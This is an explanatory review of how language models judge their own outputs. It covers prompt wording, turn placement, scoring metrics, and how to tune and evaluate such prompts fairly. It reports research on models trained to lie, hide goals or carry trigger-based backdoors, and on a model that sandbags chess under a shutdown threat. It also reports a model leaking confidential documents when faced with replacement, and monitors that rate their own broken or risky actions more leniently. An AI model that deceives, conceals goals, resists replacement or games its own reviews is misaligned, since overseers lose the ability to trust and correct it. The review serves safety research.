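# Prompt sensitivity of language models that judge their own outputs, and how to tune such prompts fairly

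## How a model is asked to judge its own output, and how the judgement is scored

In research on language models, self-evaluation means asking a model to judge something it has just written, and the request is called a self-evaluation prompt. Developers use these prompts to decide whether an answer is reliable enough to show, whether a proposed action is safe to carry out, or whether the model has stated something it does not believe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write code and then review their own pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a shared code base.

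A model's judgement of its own output is useful only if it is usually right, and its accuracy depends on both the prompt and the model. To measure that accuracy, a researcher needs a fixed task, a reliable label for each output, and a way to combine many judgements into one score.

### The basic task

Suppose a researcher asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers "James Monroe". The researcher then shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The model puts a probability of 80% on "False" and 20% on "True". The reference answer is Thomas Jefferson, so the item is labelled "incorrect" and the model's judgement is right. A model can reject its own answer in this way because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. To measure how well the model judges its answers, the researcher repeats the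 exchange over hundreds or thousands of questions and compares the judgements with the labels.

The label depends on what the model has to judge. If the model judges correctness, the label comes from outside the model and doesn't depend on what the model knew or believed. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, a program compares the answer with a reference string. For code, Khullar and colleagues take their labels from the test suite of SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and a patch counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

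Honesty is harder to judge, because a false statement can be an innocent mistake. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. If a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and it names Toronto as the capital of France, it has lied by this definition, although it has probably misled nobody. A model that gives the same answer whatever the context has made an honest error. Labelling a statement as a lie therefore requires evidence of what the model believes as well as of what is true. In one setting, Wang and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the question was neutral and incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant harm. In another, they trained a model to follow an encrypted instruction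 and deny doing so. A second model, given the decrypted instruction, then labelled the denials.

Labels of this kind contain errors. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models a question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction between the two answers as a candidate lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the full ground truth, about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers had found that some models change their answers more or less at random, which looks like a lie when only the two answers are compared. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise a more basic doubt about model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that they can test its detection. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still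 believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence, across seven families of published model organisms, that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Faulty labels may therefore explain a good score on such a test as well as a poor one.

Harm has the weakest labels. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the risk of an action from 0 to 10. For 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, they wrote the reference ratings themselves. For risky code, they planted comments in a repository that invite insecure programming and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. Every patch in that set is harmful, so one can measure whether the same patch gets a milder rating under one prompt than under another, but not whether the model can tell harmful patches from safe ones.

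### The original true-or-false question

The usual starting point is an Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers sampled an answer from a model, then built a second prompt that repeated the question, gave the sample as the "Proposed Answer", and continued with "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The prompt ended with "The proposed answer is:", and the researchers read the probability the model gave each option as the next piece of text. They called the probability of option (A) "P(True)".

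Kadavath and colleagues tested this on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming problems and a missing-word task. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. The probabilities themselves were less accurate. Without examples from the task, they tended to be near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every sample got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Adding twenty solved examples from the task to the prompt improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Showing the model several of its own samples also helped. Kadavath and colleagues did not optimise the fixed prompt, which had six worked examples, beyond what they called "simply the first prompt we tried".

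These were mostly pretrained models without the later training that makes a chat assistant, and the study set aside the possibility of deliberate deception by a model. The figures are out of date, but the method is still used. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) computes P(True) from a question that differs from the original by a few words. The benefit of size now looks less certain. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compares four open-weight models, the smallest with three billion parameters, and one frontier model. It reports that how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones did not depend systematically on model size. That comparison uses the best scoring method for each model and dataset, which may hide differences under any single method. The original question can also do little better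 than guessing, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) across three models.

### Trained detectors, and why asking is the baseline

Instead of asking the model, researchers can train a detector, a classifier fitted to labelled examples. One kind is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For their "Did-You-Lie" probe, Cooney and colleagues append a question of the form "did you lie in the last message?" to the conversation, record the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no, and fit a classifier to separate the activations after lies from those after honest statements. The other kind is a fine-tuned model. Hopkins and colleagues adjusted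 the weights of Google's Gemma-3 models on roughly 5,000 examples at a time to make them answer A for a lie and B for the truth.

Both kinds need labelled examples that resemble the cases that matter. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model to judge its own answers, and also trained a classifier to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. When trained only on trivia questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on the missing-word task. Adding that task and two others to the training data raised the AUROC on the missing-word task to 0.853.

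Labelled examples of lies are scarcest where a lie detector would be most useful. If a model knows something about its own goals that no outsider can check, nobody can label its statements about them. Wang and colleagues therefore barred every method in their study from using labels, demonstrations or other supervision that required an understanding of the test settings, though the methods could learn from unrelated data. Under that rule, asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which trained the model on unrelated examples of honest confession before asking it, reached 0.88.

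Comparisons use asking the model to judge its own output as the baseline because it needs no training data. A trained detector needs labels, so to be worth using it has to do better than asking, preferably on kinds of output that were absent from its training. Asking sometimes uses labels too, since worked examples in a prompt are labelled data, and so are the items a researcher uses to compare wordings.

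### Scores, thresholds and two summary figures

Most of these methods produce a score for each output. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts, for instance, has the model end its reply with a number from 1 to 100, higher if the statement it has just read is more likely to be inaccurate. Take eight statements, four lies and four truths, with these scores:

- lies: 80, 70, 60, 40
- truths: 55, 30, 20, 10

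The method flags a statement as a lie when its score is at or above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 50, it flags three of the four lies, a true positive rate of 3/4, and one of the four truths (the one at 55), a false positive rate of 1/4. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths, here (3/4 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.75. Plain accuracy is also 0.75 here, but the two measures can differ when the groups are unequal in size. If ten of a hundred statements are lies, a method that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.9 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

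AUROC does without a threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random positive example (here a lie) scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(lie scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

The eight scores form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a lie and a truth. The lies at 80, 70 and 60 each score above all four truths, which makes 12 pairs. The lie at 40 scores above the truths at 30, 20 and 10 but below the one at 55, which adds 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

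The same ranking supports quite different balanced accuracies, depending on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2/4 | 0/4 | 0.75 |
| 58 | 3/4 | 0/4 | 0.875 |
| 50 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0.875 |
| 25 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.75 |

If every score is halved, the order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 15/16. But the highest-scoring lie is now at 40, so a threshold of 50 catches no lies and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. Something similar happens with real detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe based on a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on their own model organisms, and found a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe ranked lies above truths more often than not, but its threshold barely separated them. Cooney and colleagues had set the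 threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and the scores on the model organisms evidently fell in a different range.

Prompted scores can also all shift in the same direction. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* notes that models tend to affirm any answer they are shown, which inflates P(True) whether or not the answer is correct. If this inflation left the ranking of answers unchanged, it would not affect the AUROC, but it would reduce accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because it measures ranking and is unaffected by badly calibrated probabilities. Someone who has to block or approve an action also needs the accuracy at a threshold, because poor calibration can affect that decision.

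In the table, thresholds of 58 and 35 both beat 50, but we can see this only from the labels of the statements under test. A fair evaluation therefore uses two separate sets of labelled data. The researcher may try different thresholds, wordings and anything else that is open to choice on the development set. After fixing those choices, the researcher runs the test set once to get the final figure. For one of their tests, Cooney and colleagues used about 5,000 samples for evaluation and another 3,000 for tuning, with different trivia questions and different instructions to lie or be honest in each set. Kadavath and colleagues were less strict in one respect, because they took the solved examples for their longer prompts from the evaluation data.

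### Whose output, and which parts of the prompt can change

A test of self-evaluation is on-policy if the judging model itself wrote the output, and off-policy if another model or a person did. The test is still off-policy if it places someone else's text in the conversation as though the judging model had written it. Off-policy tests are convenient because a researcher can collect one fixed set of outputs and show it to every model. However, they can mislead researchers about how a model will judge its own work, which it may rate more favourably, as Khullar and colleagues found.

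With the output and its label held fixed, the prompt can still move the result a long way. Hopkins and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.80 for Gemma-3-27B before any fine-tuning, depending on the type of lie and the format of the prompt. Four parts of a self-evaluation prompt are open to change:

- The wording is the question itself, which may ask whether a statement contains a factual inaccuracy, as Wang and colleagues do, or bluntly "Did you lie?".
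- The turn structure determines where the question stands: in a new context with the conversation pasted in as text (the quoted-transcript format), in the next user turn of the original conversation (the follow-up format), or in the request that also asks for the output, so that the model writes and rates it within one reply (the same-turn format).
- The context is whatever else the model sees when it judges, such as the original system prompt, a definition of lying or a few solved examples.
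- The read-out is the rule that turns the reply into a score, for instance a number that the model writes down, or the probability of the word "True", which *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up over several spellings of the word.

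## The wording of the question

Some rewordings of a self-evaluation prompt keep its meaning, such as changing "choose the best answer" to "select the most plausible answer". Others ask about a different fact. For example, a model that has made an honest mistake should answer no to "Did you lie?" but yes to "Is this statement false?" In the experiments so far, changing what the question asks about has usually changed the result a good deal, while paraphrasing the same question has usually changed it little. Several of these experiments also changed other parts of the prompt at the same time, so it is hard to tell what any one word contributes.

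### The property the question names

Wang and colleagues' main prompt for detecting lies asks whether the assistant made any "factually inaccurate" statements, without mentioning lying, and tells the model to disregard whether a statement is harmful. This wording suits their definition of a lie, which depends on what the model believes. A model can only recognise a falsehood if it knows the statement is false, so if it answers as well as it can, the statements it flags should be those it disbelieves. The wording also avoids disputes about intention, because a model that gave a wrong answer on request could reasonably deny having lied but could hardly call the answer accurate.

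Asking about accuracy works less well when the dishonesty lies in what a reply leaves out. One model in the study had already been trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. Wang and colleagues labelled its replies by asking Claude Opus 4 whether the assistant had revealed its reward-seeking tendencies, but they asked the model itself the usual question about factual accuracy. An evasive reply with no false sentences would therefore be labelled dishonest, even though the model would be right to call it accurate. Scores were much lower in this setting than in the others. The mismatch may be part of the reason, although Wang and colleagues also question how well the model knows its own goal.

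The word "lie" may also cover different cases for the model than for the researcher. Hopkins and colleagues counted sycophancy as lying, which they defined as a model dropping a belief it has stated to agree with a user who is wrong. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, it often classified such answers as not lies, and even detectors trained on some kinds of sycophancy failed to flag them. A model that answers "no" to "Did you lie?" after a sycophantic reply may be using a narrower definition than the researcher's.

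In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked a model two questions about the same answer. The belief question asks how likely the answer is to be factually correct, however persuasive it sounds. The commitment question asks how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Both use the same ten-step scale. The test items came from DeceptionBench and MASK, two collections of scenarios that pressure a model to mislead. In the conditions relevant here, the system prompt did not ask for a false answer. GPT-5-Nano then read the question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and labelled the answer as deceptive or not.

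For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, low belief ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.884 on DeceptionBench and 0.864 on MASK, while low commitment ratings reached only 0.732 and 0.723. The model, answers and labels were the same, so the gap of about 0.15 comes from the property that the question named. However, the model answered both questions in a single reply, so one rating may have influenced the other.

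Another experiment suggests why commitment is the worse guide. Asad and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for false answers that would seem honest, and then for false answers with the highest confidence the model could justify. On a set of ethical dilemmas, average commitment to the deceptive answers rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while average belief stayed below 0.08. Commitment can be high for a persuasive falsehood because the model can accurately rate it as easy to defend.

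The belief question also fails if the model gives no sign of doubting its false answer. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. One of these models, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, gave its false answers an average belief rating of 0.866. Neither its belief ratings nor its commitment ratings separated false answers from true ones much better than chance. If the training changed what the model believes, its false answers are errors rather than lies, and no question about its beliefs would expose them.

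### "Did" and "could"

A question may name the right property but ask only whether it is possible. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published experiment, shows how much this can matter, though it concerns influences on an answer rather than lies. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal. Each question included a misleading figure, about three times or one third of the true value. The models also had to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" the estimate.

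The models listed the misleading figure in 100% of trials when the list came before the estimate, and in 99.4% when it came after. Yet for 52 of the 60 combinations of question and model, the figure had moved the median estimate by less than 15%. The answer was correct, since a figure three times too high could bias an estimate. But because the models gave it almost every time, it cannot be used to distinguish the cases where the figure moved the estimate from those where it did not.

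In a second version, the models had to list only elements that had "actually changed" the estimate, compared with what they would have answered otherwise. They named the figure in 8.9% of trials when the list came first and 5.0% when it came second. These reports were somewhat informative. The models named the figure in 10 of the 24 trials in which their estimate had moved at least 15% towards it (a true positive rate of 42%), and in 15 of the other 336 (a false positive rate of 4.5%). The balanced accuracy is therefore about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a question that always gets a yes.

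The fall of more than 90 percentage points overstates the effect of changing one verb, because the second version also added the word "only" and an explicit comparison with an estimate made without the figure. The scoring changed too, and a model checking the lists now counted the figure only if it was listed as an actual influence. For seven of the eight combinations in which the figure had a measurable effect, the median estimate was exactly the planted number. In those cases, the models may have been citing the figure as a source rather than drifting towards it.

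A similar problem could arise with judgements of safety. Almost any shell command could do harm in some circumstances, so asking a model whether its action "could" be harmful may produce a yes regardless of how dangerous the particular command is.

### "You", "the assistant" and a rubric

Hopkins and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of wordings for lie detection. They tried four prompts before fine-tuning any detector. One asks the model directly, "Did you lie?", and another asks about "the assistant" in the third person. The other two add a rubric to these, a set of rules for what counts as a lie. The rubric lists ten kinds of lie, including direct falsehood, omission, exaggeration and half-truths. It also covers borderline cases; for instance, an unsupported claim is not a lie unless evidence contradicts it.

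Third-person prompts did better than direct ones across model sizes. Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model tested, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while models smaller than Gemma-3-27B were near chance. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, but that range covers different types of lie as well as different prompts. We therefore can't work out the prompt spread from it, meaning how much the score varies across reasonable versions of the same prompt. For any one type of lie, scores from the four prompts might differ by as much as 0.34 or hardly at all.

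Hopkins and colleagues suggest two reasons why asking in the third person works better. A model that has been playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question addresses it as "you", and a question about "the assistant" may let it step outside the role.

The other explanation is that a model may have no access to the process that produced its answer. In one setting, worked examples taught the models that a starred option is correct. The models then chose starred options that were wrong and justified them without mentioning the star. A model may be unable to tell that the star caused its choice, whereas an outside reader can see the star in the transcript. But the direct prompts also include the transcript, so a model asked "Did you lie?" can see the star too. This explanation therefore holds only if the word "you" makes the model rely less on the transcript.

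Neither explanation may be needed, because the prompts differ in much more than grammatical person. The templates printed in the post compare as follows:

| | Direct | Third-person | Direct with rubric | Third-person with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | "you" | "the assistant" | "you" | "the assistant" |
| Definitions of lying | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, plus six types of lie to choose from |
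| System messages shown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form of the answer | A or B | Score from 1 to 100 | A or B | Label and score from 1 to 100 |

The two prompts without "rubric" in their names differ in more than the subject of the question. The third-person prompt lets the model write out its analysis before giving a score, while the direct prompt expects a single letter. If reasoning or a finer scale helps, the third-person prompt could do better even if the subject of the question made no difference. It also leaves out the system messages, which could help or hurt. In a chess setting, the system message tells the model that playing above a certain rating will lead to its shutdown, which reveals the motive for a bad move. Without that message, the lie should be harder to spot. On the other hand, removing a system message that assigns a role may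 make it easier for the model to judge the transcript from the outside.

The two rubric prompts make a closer comparison, since both include definitions and system messages and let the model reason. They still differ in transcript layout, the list of lie types and answer format. If the third-person prompt did better here, that would be stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the subject of the question matters.

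The direct prompts also mix the second and third person. They first describe the model as "a careful adjudicator" deciding whether "the assistant" lied, and then ask, "Did you lie?" A model that takes "you" to mean the adjudicator should answer no, whatever the transcript contains. Some of the direct question's poor performance may come from this confusion rather than from reluctance to confess.

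The post is also unclear about which prompts include the definitions. Its text describes the rubric version as the same question paired with a detailed definition of lying, which implies that the plain direct question has none. In the printed templates, however, both direct prompts have a place for the definitions, and the version "with rubric" adds only an instruction to think before answering. If the templates are right, comparing the two direct prompts tests the effect of reasoning, not the effect of the rubric.

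Even a clean gain from the rubric would need careful interpretation, because GPT-5 used essentially the same rubric to label the lies. A model that sees the rubric learns how the researchers will mark its answers, so it may agree with the labels more often without recognising its own falsehoods any better. Such a gain is useful to someone who wants to apply this particular standard, but it may disappear on a test with different labels.

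The rubric is also inconsistent in places. It prohibits inferring intent, yet defines omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information. It also refers to a correct answer in the task's metadata. GPT-5 had this answer for its labelling, but the templates for the judged models do not include it.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which of these differences matters, a researcher can start from a single prompt and change one part of it in each new version. Every version then judges the same outputs against the same labels. A suitable starting prompt might show the whole transcript, including system messages, ask "Did the assistant lie?" and request only a score from 1 to 100. These changes each alter one factor:

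| Factor | Starting prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Did the assistant lie?" | "Did the assistant make a false statement?" |
| Definition | None | "A lie is a statement that its speaker believes to be false." |
| Stated author | None | "You wrote the assistant's turns." |
| System messages | Included | Left out |
| Reasoning | Score only | Short analysis, then score |

Grammatical person needs more care, because "Did you lie?" also implies that the model wrote the text. To isolate the effect of grammatical person, both versions of the prompt should say "You wrote the assistant's turns" before asking either "Did the assistant lie?" or "Did you lie?".

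Since all versions judge the same outputs, the researcher can compare two versions by the difference between their AUROCs. To see how much that difference depends on the particular sample, the researcher can redraw the test questions at random with replacement, recompute both AUROCs, and repeat this many times. Writing several paraphrases of each version also helps. If the AUROCs for paraphrases of "Did you lie?" differ by 0.05, a gap of 0.05 between one "you" prompt and one "assistant" prompt is weak evidence that grammatical person matters.

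Single changes can miss effects that depend on one another. Suppose a test gave these AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

| | No definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| "Did the assistant lie?" | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The definition adds 0.07 for the direct question but only 0.01 for the third-person question, so a researcher who started from the third-person question might drop it. The definition may help more with the direct question because it clarifies what "lie" means when the model has to apply the word to itself. The advantage of the third person also depends on the definition, and is 0.08 without one and 0.02 with one. The six factors discussed here have 64 combinations if each has two versions, which is too many for most studies. A reasonable compromise is to test single changes first, and then all combinations of the two or three factors that seem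 to matter most.

Wang and colleagues ran one test of this kind. Their main prompt did not tell the model that it had written the transcript. They thought this might be a disadvantage when the lie concerned something only the model could know, such as its own hidden goal. In a variant, they added only that the assistant "is another instance of yourself" and so shares the model's knowledge. This did not improve the AUROC.

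This suggests that hiding who wrote the text does not fully explain why third-person prompts work. The scores could still have shifted uniformly, since that would leave the AUROC unchanged. Khullar and colleagues measured such shifts using explicit authorship labels, and also varied the question's position in the conversation.

The result is also weak evidence about the effect of asking "Did you lie?", because the variant still referred to "the assistant". Wang and colleagues also wrote a second-person prompt, "Did you make any factually inaccurate statements in your last response?", but they put it in the follow-up format, so it differs from their main prompt in both grammatical person and turn structure.

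### Paraphrases and stronger models

The measured differences are smaller when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to the same question and then choose the best one, to test whether models are better at choosing than at answering. They also tried other wordings with LLaMA-2 13B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check that a poor prompt had not caused the result. The model's choice was correct 22.8% of the time with "Choose the final answer from those" and 21.9% with a longer instruction to evaluate each option critically and select the most plausible. The difference is about 12 of the 1,319 problems.

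This is limited evidence that wording does not matter. Picking one of the model's answers at random would have scored 28.3%, so neither wording got the model to do the task usefully. Under the original wording, about 13% of its replies failed to name an option in the required form, and the researchers gave those replies the score of the worst available answer. A paraphrase can hardly bring out an ability that the model lacks, so we cannot infer from the small difference how much wording matters for models that have the ability.

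Newer models have been less sensitive to phrasing on at least one demanding test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past versions of the Law School Admission Test, an American exam in logical reasoning and reading. Each model answered under three prompts: the bare question, a prompt that assigned an expert persona and prescribed a method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Ku then tested whether pairs of prompts gave accuracies within two percentage points of each other, with nine such tests for each model:

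| Model | Bare question | Persona and method | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |

The last column doesn't establish that weak models are sensitive to wording and strong ones are not. The two small models, like the strong ones, changed by no more than 1.5 points on average. They failed the equivalence tests because their results varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent, which doesn't show that the prompts differed. The strong models had accuracies close to 100%, which left them almost no room to vary. All the models were answering exam questions, not judging their own answers.

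Ku also ran the three prompts on a separate set of 77 questions, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, a statistically significant spread of 17 points. On the 1,037 questions, the spread was 1.5 points and the prompts ranked in a different order. A researcher who had seen only the smaller test would have reported that wording had a large effect and recommended the letter-only prompt.

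The lie-detection results of Hopkins and colleagues look similar, with a range of 0.34 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.01 for Qwen3-235B. Here too the stronger model is close to the ceiling, where small differences in AUROC can matter more than they seem to. The better prompt raises its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the share of lie-truth pairs it ranks in the wrong order, from about two in a hundred to about one. The two models also come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

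More capable models can also be sensitive to the wording of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models whose replies changed so much between the "could bias" and "actually changed" wordings. A more capable model may follow the exact wording more closely, and if the question is about the wrong thing, the model will still answer it accurately.

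## Where the question is placed in the conversation

Moving a self-evaluation prompt to another place in the conversation can change the answer even if the wording stays almost the same. Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each user or assistant turn begins. An output therefore looks like something the model said earlier if it is in an assistant turn, and like material for review if it is in a user turn.

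### One patch in three formats

Suppose a model writes a patch for a software issue, and a developer wants it to rate the patch's correctness. The table shows what the model receives in each format. The requests are taken from the prompts of Khullar and colleagues.

| | Quoted transcript | Follow-up | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A new context with one user message, which holds the issue and the patch | The conversation that contains the patch, then a new user message | One user message with the issue, before any patch exists |
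| The request | "Please rate the correctness of the patch" | "Now rate the correctness of the above patch" | "Then rate the correctness of your patch" |
| Where the patch stands | In the user's message | In an earlier assistant turn | In the reply the model is still writing |

The quoted-transcript format has a short and a long form. Khullar and colleagues paste in only the issue and the patch, and use this as their baseline. For lie detection, Wang and colleagues paste in the whole conversation, with a letter before each turn to show who is speaking.

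The follow-up format works even if the conversation never took place. A developer can write any text into the assistant's turn, a technique called prefilling, and then ask the model about it. Researchers use this to show a model someone else's patch as though the model had written it.

In the same-turn format, a model can know from the start that it will have to rate its own patch. Khullar and colleagues may not have captured this in their experiments, because their same-turn patches came from a model that had not also been asked for a rating, which they list as a limitation.

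### Self-attribution bias

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model rating the same output more favourably when the format implies that the model produced it. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven. It also describes ratings from 0 to 10, while the printed prompts for code correctness use 1 to 10.

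The clearest result concerns code correctness, where test suites supply the labels. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch was in a user's message (the baseline), 0.92 in the follow-up format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that out of 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, the ratings put about one, eight and eleven pairs in the wrong order, respectively.

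Most of the loss comes from the wrong patches. Their ratings rose more than those of correct patches when the format implied that the model had written them, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. This may be partly because a correct patch that already gets a 9 has little room to rise on the scale. A developer who merges code based on these ratings would let through more broken patches.

In one experiment on risky code, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the format implied that the model had written it.

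Some individual ratings moved across the whole scale. In a simulated office, an AI assistant faces replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a disclosure 9 or 10 in a new context, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer across the computer-use settings, where models operated a computer interface by clicking and typing. However, the researchers excluded cases from these settings in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. Some of those models may have become more suspicious in the self-attributed format, so excluding them could make the bias look larger than it was.

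Khullar and colleagues varied how many hidden reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use when it rated risky code. They saw no consistent change in the bias, though longer reasoning weakened it in some cases.

Telling the model who wrote the patch also had little effect. The researchers put the patch in a user's message and said that the model had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings for these versions were typically within 0.5 points of each other. Instructions such as "judge this fairly" changed little either. Risk ratings fell much further when the models had actually written the insecure patches and the format implied that they had.

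### Tests on other models' outputs

Developers often check a prompt on a fixed set of outputs, which can hide the bias when the prompt asks a model to judge its own outputs. In Khullar and colleagues' off-policy test of code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 at baseline and in both the follow-up and same-turn formats. A developer who saw only these figures would conclude that the format makes no difference.

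The developer might also choose a bad threshold. Suppose another model's broken patches get an average rating of 4, and the developer approves anything rated 6 or more. If the rating model adds two points to its own broken patches, many of them will pass. (These numbers are invented.)

The gap between 0.99 and 0.89 is hard to interpret because the caption of the figure that plots these ratings describes two different raters. GPT-5 rates its own code in the on-policy arm, and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code in the off-policy arm. The AUROC may have been lower on-policy because GPT-5 was judging its own work, or because GPT-5 is more sensitive to the format than Claude Sonnet 4, regardless of who wrote the code. The main text contradicts the caption by naming Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for the whole comparison. The methods section states that the paper presents no same-turn results on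 off-policy data, but one of the two 0.99 values is a same-turn result on off-policy data.

Separating the two explanations would require GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to rate both their own patches and each other's in every format. If GPT-5's AUROC drops only on its own patches, authorship matters. If it drops as much on Claude's patches, the format strongly affects GPT-5's ratings regardless of which model wrote the patch.

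Khullar and colleagues report something close to this for average ratings, though not for AUROC. They had models rate one another's code, and ratings shifted most from baseline to follow-up when a model rated its own. This is better evidence for an effect of authorship, because each model rates both its own code and other models' code. But judging by the appendix, the researchers told the rating model in these experiments that a different model had written the output, which weakens the evidence. If the follow-up prompts included that statement, it might have removed some of the bias, and a developer who prefills another model's patch without that statement could get a different result.

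Other off-policy tests gave mixed results. Ratings still shifted noticeably in the 200 computer-use scenarios, although the rating models had not produced any of the actions. When ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven shifted the opposite way on average, judging an essay more harshly when the format presented it as their own. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma-3-27B. A developer who relied on the essay test might conclude that the follow-up format makes most of these models stricter, when it may make them more lenient about their own work.

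### Follow-up questions about lies

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues found that the follow-up format also did worse for lie detection, with lower balanced accuracy than their quoted-transcript prompt at a threshold of 50 on a scale up to 100.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of position, because the two prompts also differ in grammatical person, and only the transcript prompt tells the model to read and analyse the conversation carefully. A follow-up also leaves the original system prompt in force. In addition, the comparison uses a fixed threshold. If the follow-up format only lowered all the scores, a lower threshold could recover the loss. A lower threshold could not recover the loss in the code ratings of Khullar and colleagues, where the ranking itself got worse.

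Developers still use follow-up questions because they are simple to add and require little extra computation. An agent's software already holds the conversation, so it only has to add one message. As the model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the key-value cache. It can reuse those results if a new request begins with exactly the same text. After a conversation of 50,000 tokens, a follow-up question of 100 tokens requires the model to process only the 100 new ones. A quoted transcript begins differently, so the model has to process all 50,100. The same-turn format requires even less computation because it needs no second request.

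Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid by copying the transcript and the action into a new context. They advise developers who keep the follow-up format not to rely mainly on tests that use fixed outputs from elsewhere.

### Role and the self-correction blind spot

One explanation for these effects is that chat models learn to treat the two roles differently, often checking what the user has written but tending to continue from what the assistant has written. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is "3". The model corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when it is in its own reply.

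Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

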